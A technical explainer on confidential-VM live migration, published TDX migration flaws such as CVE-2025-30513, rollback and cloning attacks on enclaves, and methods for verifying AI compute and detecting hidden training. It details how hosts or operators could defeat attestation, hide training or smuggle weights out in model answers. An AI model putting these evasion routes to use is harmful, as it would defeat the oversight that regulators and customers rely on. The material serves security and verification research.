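Google Cloud live-migrates confidential VMs only if they use SEV, an older AMD technology that lacks SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Google Cloud's *Live migration* listed only one supported machine type, N2D with third-generation EPYC chips, and its *Release notes* added C3D on 7 April 2026. Google's infrastructure coordinates the move "transparently to your workload".

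Google Cloud stops SEV-SNP and TDX machines for maintenance instead of live-migrating them, with one hour's notice for SEV-SNP and seven days for TDX. This is inconvenient for a model server, which has to reload its weights, but it also means the VM has to relaunch and pass a new attestation check before it receives the key. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Amazon live-migrates SEV-SNP or TDX machines.

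### Microsoft's review of TDX migration

Microsoft and Intel spent four months reviewing TDX 1.5, the version that introduced live migration. They examined the code and design manually, supported by an emulator that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware. They investigated 29 attack vectors and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration (Hania, Villard et al., 2024, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*).

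One of the four came from circular trust. A verifier trusted the migration service because its hash appeared in the VM's report, but during a move only the migration service protected the data behind that report. A host could build a malicious VM with a malicious migration service and get the migration key from the service. The host could then decrypt the VM's record, insert the launch measurement of a genuine VM and import the result, even on the same machine. The TDX module would then sign a report with the false measurement. The host could also imitate VMs that don't allow migration, because the import function didn't check the migratable setting.

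Intel now has the destination module calculate the service's hash itself, so a malicious service shows up in the report. If the host uses a genuine service at the destination, that service will not work with a malicious one at the source.

Another flaw affected VMs that had already passed attestation. TDX allowed a host to reattach a migration service by its identifier, and the host could forge that identifier with the same trick. The host could therefore wait until a VM had received its secrets, attach a malicious service, and export and decrypt the VM's memory. Intel removed the reattachment feature.

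### Google's review and CVE-2025-30513

Google reviewed the TDX module with Intel in the second and third quarters of 2025, when the module had grown by 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) focuses on live migration and on running several VMs inside one confidential VM. The reviewers examined the interface functions by hand, used static analysis and Google's Gemini model to look for bugs, and tested attacks on real TDX hardware. They left out the migration service, which they did not consider ready, and a closed-source component that checks the platform's configuration. Microsoft's review did not cover the migration service either, so this service, which applies the policy and transfers the keys, has received less scrutiny than the module.

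The Google team found five vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* reports that the collaboration lasted five months and also identified 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements. Four of the vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's memory. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, let a host take over a confidential VM completely. Intel (2026) classifies it as a race condition and rates it 7.9 out of 10 on the older of two severity scales.

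The flaw is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap within step 4 of the migration. Importing the fixed state takes a while, so the TDX module lets the host interrupt the import and resume it later. The module checked each setting as it arrived and rejected any migratable VM with debug mode on. During an interruption, however, the half-imported VM still had the status "uninitialised", so the host could call the function that sets up a new VM. That function wrote the debug setting before it checked the rest of the request. If a later check failed, it returned an error but left the debug setting on. The host could then resume the import, and the module finished it without checking the settings again.

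Once debug mode was on, the host could read the key for the incoming data and decrypt the VM's entire state. This worked even if the source machine was honest and the migration service was genuine. A host could also do this alone by starting a migration to itself, never finishing it, and reading the VM's memory page by page.

In the running example, the host could wait until the company had attested the VM and released the key, then attack on day 12. Afterwards, it could abort the migration and let the original VM continue. The debug setting would change only in the imported copy, so the original's next report would still show debug mode off.

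Intel's fix gives a VM a new status as soon as its import begins, which blocks the set-up function. The fix is part of recovery 21, which default collateral won't reflect until February 2027. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

The attack works only on migratable VMs. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is off until the fix is deployed everywhere, and to keep reviewing their migration policy after that, since a lax policy could let the host move a VM to a vulnerable machine. Refusing migratable VMs seems sensible even after the fix is deployed, because two reviews, published 18 months apart, each found a way to defeat TDX through the import functions. A customer whose cloud doesn't migrate TDX VMs loses nothing by refusing.

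### A restored guest with valid reports

A snapshot saves a VM's state so that someone can restore it later, even if the original VM has kept running. Intel's migration protocol doesn't support snapshots, because both machines have to be running during the move. But the host controls the disk, so it can copy whatever a VM saves there and put the old copy back later.

Sealing protects a file against reading and alteration, but an enclave that loads a sealed file can't tell whether it is the latest version (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, *The Forking Way*, 2024).

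Suppose a customer has paid for 1,000 answers from the model server. After each answer, the VM seals to disk the number of answers left, an encryption key, and the seed for its next random values.

| Moment | Answers left | Next random value | Attestation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12: the host copies the disk | 600 | r | Valid |
| Day 14: the customer has used every answer | 0 | A later value | Valid |
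| Day 15: the host restores the copy and restarts the VM | 600 | r again | Valid |

On day 15 the VM starts from the approved image, responds to a new nonce and receives the key to the weights. The company can tell from the VM's new identifier that it has restarted, but not which saved state it loaded. The customer gets 600 free answers, and the host can repeat the restore any number of times.

The repeated random value can expose other customers' data. Many encryption methods combine a message bit by bit with a key stream, which depends on the key and a value that the program must never use twice. The sign ⊕ stands for this combination. If the VM uses r for message m₁ on day 12, after the host's copy, and again for message m₂ on day 15, it produces

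c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k

Combining the two encrypted messages removes the key stream k:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

If the host knows m₁, for example because it posed as a customer, it can calculate m₂. The VM can avoid this by drawing new randomness from the processor at every start. New randomness doesn't help with the answer count, which the VM can get only from its saved state.

### Rollback and cloning

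Wilde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forking, their term for splitting a program's history. Let f be the program's rule for updating its state, s₀ the starting state, and i₁ and i₂ two inputs.

| | Processing of i₁ | Processing of i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) | s₂ = f(s₁, i₂) |
| Rollback | s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) | After a restart from s₀: f(s₀, i₂) |
| Cloning | First copy: f(s₀, i₁) | Second copy: f(s₀, i₂) |

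If s₀ contains 600 unused answers and each input uses all of them, rollback and cloning both yield 1,200 answers. Rollback requires a restart with old data, while cloning runs two copies at the same time without either having to load old data.

SGX can't distinguish two enclaves that run the same program on the same machine, and both can open the same sealed files. A program can create a new key pair at each start and use the public key as its identity, which distinguishes the copies but does not prevent rollback. AMD's VM identifiers could also distinguish two confidential VMs if the company records which one it has accepted.

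### Counters and ledgers

To detect a rollback, the VM has to compare its saved state with something the host can't turn back, such as a monotonic counter, which can only go up. Before each save, the VM adds one to the counter and seals the new number with its state. When it restarts, it accepts only a state whose number matches the counter.

If a VM raises its counter before saving its state, a crash between the two steps leaves the counter at n + 1 and the newest saved state at n, so the VM rejects its own valid data. If it saves first, it has to accept a state that is one step ahead of the counter. The host could then stop the VM just before each increase and try different inputs from the same starting point.

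The counter can be in a chip such as a physical TPM. This needs no network, but writes are slow and gradually wear out the chip's memory. The counter also stays on the original host if the VM moves.

A replicated counter service keeps the number in several TEEs on different machines. Suppose there are n replicas, and every update and every reading needs replies from q of them. Any two such groups then have at least

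2q − n

members in common. With five replicas and groups of four, the overlap is three, so a reading still finds the latest number if two replicas have restarted and forgotten it. But the service stops if two replicas are offline, and an operator who runs all five can restart them together.

An outside ledger, such as a blockchain, can store a hash of each new state or the inputs from which the VM can rebuild it. Wilde and colleagues note that the program can then update its state only as fast as the ledger accepts entries. Some blockchains may also replace their newest entries. The VM also needs to see the real ledger, but all its network traffic passes through the host.

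| | Hardware counter | Replicated service | Outside ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each save | A slow write to one chip | A network exchange with several machines | A ledger entry |
| After a move | Out of reach | Available | Available |
| Main weakness | Wear, and loss of the chip | Simultaneous restarts | An old or false copy of the ledger |

The company's key server could probably hold the counter for the model server, since the VM has to contact the key server after a restart anyway. If the VM saves its state and raises the counter once a minute, a restart can undo about a minute of work.

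Counters are less effective against cloning. If two copies share a counter, the second one to save will detect that the number has changed. But a copy that only answers questions and never saves won't change the counter, so the counter won't reveal that copy.

### Forking attacks on three blockchains

Blockchains that run private programs in TEEs should be well placed to prevent forking, because they have a ledger. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 such designs, from academic proposals to systems in use, all of which can run on SGX. They found four defences: keeping no changing state in the enclave, giving the enclave a new identity at each start, relying on a fixed group of clients to compare what they see, and tying the enclave's state to the ledger.

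An enclave that keeps no changing state has nothing to roll back, but if its result depends on chance, the host can start many copies and keep the result it prefers. Earlier researchers had judged the FastKitten design safe from forking by rollback, but Wilde and colleagues found a cloning attack on it.

They also found attacks on three production-ready platforms, and all three use cloning:

- On Phala, an attacker can run two copies of a program with the same code and address and choose which one answers a customer. The customer can't tell them apart and may receive an answer based on old data.
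- On Secret Network, a second copy of a program can answer queries from a different state, despite measures that other researchers had proposed against rollback.
- On Ten, which processes private transactions in batches for another blockchain, an attacker can start extra enclaves to improve their chance of proposing the next batch.

Queries on Phala and Secret Network don't go through the ledger, so its ordering doesn't protect them. Suppose nine other operators on Ten run one enclave each, and every enclave has the same chance. An attacker who runs nine enclaves instead of one raises their chance from 10% to 50%.

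The researchers reported the attacks in July 2024. Ten acknowledged the problem that month, and Phala and Secret Network did so in April 2025.

### When to require a new attestation

The company should require new evidence whenever the VM changes machines or restarts, another copy asks for access, or the platform's status changes. A different party can detect each event.

| Event | Who can detect it | What a new report adds |
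|---|---|---|
| Move to another machine | The migration services during the move; the verifier at the next report | The new platform and its firmware version |
| Restart | The key server, if the VM has to request its key again | The new launch and VM identifier |
| Restoration of old saved state | Whoever keeps the counter or ledger | Nothing about the age of the state |
| Start of a second copy | The key server, if it tracks each copy separately | A separate identifier on SEV-SNP |
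| New flaw in the platform | The verifier, from vendor data | The version now running |

The host can detect every move and restart, but the company can't rely on it to report them. A VM with a sealed key could also restart without contacting the key server, so a company that wants to detect restarts should not let the VM seal its key.

The migration service is the best place to check a move. Intel allows anyone to write one, so the company could supply a service that requires approval of the destination from the company's verifier before sending the migration key. The company would check the service's hash on day 0, and a verifier outage would only delay moves. Without such a service, the company depends on repeated attestation. If it checks every ten minutes, the host could move the VM to an outdated machine just after one check and bring it back before the next, and both reports would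 show the original machine.

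## What attestation can show about AI computation over a period

A regulator, a treaty partner or a large customer may want to know what a data centre's chips computed this month, and how much. A launch report shows only which software one machine started with. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say the verifier has to confirm both that the work the operator declares took place as described and that the operator did no other large-scale work. Ruling out undeclared work is harder, because a valid report about one program is no evidence that the chips ran nothing else.

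### A month of 10,000 accelerators

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula with which a cloud provider can work out a customer's use over a period:

operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it, an effective 4 × 10¹⁴. The total is

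10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about two. At those rates, 10²⁵ operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 trillion tokens, or to generate about 71 trillion tokens with it for customers. The machines could have started from the same attested image in both cases, because an image with an operating system, drivers and a general AI framework can be used for either task, depending on what is loaded later.

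Even a complete set of valid reports would leave several gaps:

- **Inputs and weights.** The launch measurement usually covers neither the training data nor the model. Inspecting the files that leave the data centre may not help, because Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output.
- **Time between reports.** Repeated attestation shortens these intervals but does not count the work done in them.
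- **Chips never enrolled.** A chip that never sends a report cannot fail a check.
- **Split work.** An operator can spread a large training run over several cloud providers, or describe its stages as unrelated smaller runs.
- **The total.** The AMD and Intel reports have no field that counts operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for serving customers while all of it is training one model.

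### Shavit's proposal and proof-of-learning

An early plan for closing these gaps came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and it covers large training runs only. It has three parts:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also saves a hash of the copy where the operator cannot change it.
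2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints of the weights. For every hash the verifier finds, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
3. Governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, so that the verifier can pick chips at random and inspect them physically.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because the operator could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit includes physical inspection because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its attestation, but would struggle to hide the damage.

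Suppose 10,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips spend 30 days on a forbidden run, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. A chip in the run then holds at least one snapshot with probability 1 − exp(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding such a chip, the verifier has to inspect

log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.095) ≈ 23.1

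or 24 chips. The number rises steeply when the run uses a smaller share of the chips. Shavit estimated that catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year. That is work for about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The plan left hard problems open, including how the firmware finds the weights in memory and how it tells AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until the firmware can make that distinction, some chips need an exemption, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor.

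The transcript check builds on a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let developers prove that they had trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them and accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records. The attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) require the forger to be able to modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes records that pass verification although they contain updates no honest training could produce. The forger does the heavy computation for the largest updates, which the original method selects for checking, and fakes the others with little computation.

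Shavit's verifier faces a stronger opponent than Jia's, because the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. One simple defence is to require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so the operator cannot pass off the middle of a long run as the start of a short one. But in 2023 nobody had a method with proven security, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated this approach as requiring research and development.

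### How many segments to recompute

Suppose a fraction f of the segments in a record is false. The operator commits to the record, for example by publishing a hash of it, and only then does the verifier choose k segments at random. The chance that at least one of them is false is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1% and k = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of false segments | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
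|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the record, so sampling suits large runs. If a record has 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 0.3% of the work.

Sampling is much weaker against a deception that needs only one false segment. For example, an operator who joins the records of two different runs has to falsify only the segment where they meet. In a record of 100,000 segments, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of including that segment. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

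The formula also assumes that recomputation always separates true segments from false ones, but numerical differences between machines make this untrue. Chips round their results, so the order of additions affects the sum. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the type of GPU, the software version and how the work is divided among chips. Small differences grow over long computations.

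The verifier therefore has to tolerate some deviation. If each check has a chance d of exposing a false segment and a chance e of rejecting a true one, the chance of exposing a forgery falls to 1 − (1 − f × d)ᵏ, and the chance that an honest operator fails at least one check is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. If d is 50%, the 95% in the example drops to 78%. If e is 0.1%, an honest operator fails at least one of the 300 checks 26% of the time. A single failure should therefore lead to further checks before any accusation.

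Another solution is to remove the differences. *Verde* (2025) includes a library that performs additions in the same order on different hardware, so that honest machines get identical results. Several providers run the same training job, and if they disagree, a referee has a small part of it repeated to settle the dispute. The method works if at least one provider is honest, but it takes at least twice the computation of a single run. For language model answers, *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the usual fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order, and releases only those that match.

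### Training records in 2026

Recent designs make it harder to prepare for the checks. In *SciCheck* (2026), a trainer publishes one hash covering all the checkpoints of an epoch (one pass through the training data). Randomness generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so it never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider submits its commitment only after training, but the task fixes the order of the data beforehand, which leaves less room for forgery.

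Saving full checkpoints is still slow for large models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead record a small fingerprint of the weights at every update. They multiply the weights by fixed matrices, hash the much smaller result, and add it to a signed chain along with hashes of the training data. A forger has to change many weights at once to keep the fingerprint intact, which makes the forgery easier to detect when the system replays an update.

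The system replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected added, removed and substituted training data with near certainty at the levels earlier research had found harmful. Training the largest model on two GPUs took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

Liu and Sharma do not use a TEE. Their signing program runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer cannot copy or alter it because its code is obfuscated. This may be enough for a research leaderboard, which is one of their uses, but it seems a weak defence against a government or a large AI company. The record also covers only one training run, so a trainer could submit a flawless record while using other chips for something else.

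A TEE can check training even if it is too slow to run it. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary GPU computes the updates while a TEE holds the trusted copy of the model and recomputes a random selection of them. If the results differ too much, the TEE stops the training; otherwise it signs a certificate at the end. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers can recompute recorded blocks of training or inference in several TEEs at once. In this design, the machines that did the original work do not have to stay uncompromised for a month, because the TEE only has to be sound during the check.

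### Recomputing a model's answers

Verifying a service that answers customers' requests is somewhat easier, because each answer is a short computation that the verifier can repeat separately. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint after every 32 tokens. The fingerprint encodes the last layer's 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs least.

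The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small deviations. This is much faster than the original work because the verifier can process all the tokens in one pass, while the provider had to generate them one after another. In tests with three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. For the 71 trillion tokens in the example, the fingerprints would take up almost 580 terabytes, which is manageable for a data centre of that size.

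With cryptographic proofs, the verifier would not have to repeat the computation or trust any hardware, but generating the proofs still takes a lot of computing time. Ong and colleagues calculated that one earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a dishonest operator can use these choices to smuggle data out in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a verifier can replay the choices and judge which deviations are legitimate, and tests its method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) also replays answers with shared randomness, but it was not evaluated with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens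 for a larger one to check.

These methods verify only the answers that the provider submits. If the provider secretly uses 2,000 of the 10,000 accelerators to train a model, every answer from the other 8,000 can still pass.

### Counting operations

To find hidden work, the verifier needs a total that the operator cannot falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler chip. This guarantee processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and can sign statements about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains how such devices could count the operations behind a model:

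1. Each AI chip restarts with empty memory, and its guarantee processor creates a new identifier with a count of zero.
2. Whenever the AI chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches a list of all the chips that contributed to it, with the count for each.
3. The receiving device merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
4. When data leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate with the full list.

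The list has to keep each chip's count separate. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips exchanged only totals, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. Even with a million contributing chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

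An operator could still disguise the results of an earlier run as outside data, which would reset the count. To prevent this, an auditor could vouch for the data, or the devices could accept only data at least several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, an operator would need ten runs and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats hardware limits on operations as dependent on developing such devices, and still lists task splitting as a risk.

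Existing chips have counters that could help measure AI computation over a period. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates a GPU's rate of computation from its clock speed and the activity of its matrix units, without changes to the workload. Operators can use these estimates to find inefficient jobs. A verifier would need the hardware to sign the readings, because a dishonest operator could falsify them using the software that collects them.

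### Accounting for chip-hours

Without a trusted counter, the verifier can compare the declared work with the time available. Baker and colleagues calculate the chip-hours that the declared work explains as

declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The 10,000 accelerators provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator shows, with recomputed samples, that they performed the full 10²⁵ operations on declared work. If the verifier assumes an effective rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, this work appears to account for every hour. If the operator has secretly improved the software to reach 5 × 10¹⁴, however, the declared work took only 5.76 million chip-hours, and the remaining 1.44 million are enough for another 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

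If the verifier assumes the higher rate to be safe, an honest operator who achieves only 4 × 10¹⁴ will be unable to account for a fifth of their hours. The right rate is hard to determine because the utilisation of AI chips can range from below 1% to about 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. Chip-hour accounting is therefore better at ruling out a secret project that uses most of a data centre than one that uses a tenth of it.

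### Monitoring network links

A verifier can also limit communication between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, the group needs only about 1 megabyte per second to send its answers. At that speed, sending one full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 38 hours, which is far too long for ordinary training across groups. The limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

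*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device at the edge of the data centre that records everything entering and leaving. The device overwrites the unused parts of packet headers, sends packets on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents. The verifier receives only the hashes and later selects some to check. The operator must then show, in a facility that protects the data, that declared work produced the corresponding traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

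Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signal to check. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody had built one when they published the design, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100 gigabits per second on a typical link.

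The main leak is through the models' answers. Even when answers are replayed, numerical differences leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. If the 10,000 accelerators each generate 2,000 tokens a second, their answers could carry 2 megabits of hidden data per second, or roughly 650 gigabytes in 30 days. In this worst case, the operator could send out a 200-gigabyte model three times. The device monitors only traffic, so it also can't detect a secret computation whose results stay in the building.

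Taps between servers could reveal more of the computation. But at 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

### Monitoring electrical power

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a coil outside the chip. A monitor trained on the current during declared work raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well.

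The monitor can also fail silently, because if the operator trains a model while the verifier records the reference data, the monitor treats training as normal. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work took place either. The operator also chooses the number formats, clock speeds and input values, so the same electricity use can correspond to different amounts of computation.

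### The case for and against attested chips

The methods differ in what they require the verifier to trust, and most have had only small tests.

| Method | Largest published test | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's weight snapshots | None; a design | The chips' firmware and the register of chips |
| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion parameters, two GPUs | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine |
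| TOPLOC | Three models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters | Its own copy of the model and its own hardware |
| Operation counts passed between chips | None; a design | The guarantee processors and their cases |
| Hashes of data-centre traffic | A software simulation | The absence of other routes out of the building |
| Supply-current monitor | 23.4 hours of recordings | The sensor and the reference data |

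Baker and colleagues point out that firmware on a chip can log the code and data directly, while external devices have to infer what the chip is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. Attestation can show that the approved logging firmware is present. The chip can also count the logs it has signed, so that the operator cannot delete one unnoticed. For the time between checks, Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

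TEEs also help with confidentiality. An operator may refuse to hand over model weights for recomputation, and a verifier may not want to reveal its tests. A TEE can run the tests on the weights without showing either side the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The first objection is that the same chips would do the work and report on it. The operator keeps them in its own building and could use the hardware attacks described earlier to forge a launch measurement, so that a machine that logs nothing appears to run approved logging firmware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Firmware updates cannot fix every flaw, and fixing the rest could mean replacing millions of chips. In a treaty between rivals,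 one side may also distrust the country that designed or manufactured the chips.

External methods avoid these problems but have others. Recomputing secret workloads requires a cluster that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Traffic records are useful only if inspectors can rule out hidden cables and radio links.

How far someone can rely on attestation depends on who they are and what they suspect. A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model can probably rely on attested hardware and occasional recomputation, because the provider would gain too little to justify a physical attack on the chips. A state that suspects a rival of training a forbidden model should use attestation mainly to identify chips and firmware, and should compare the chips' logs with power and network records from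 devices it has inspected itself. The rival would have to falsify these records consistently for the whole period.
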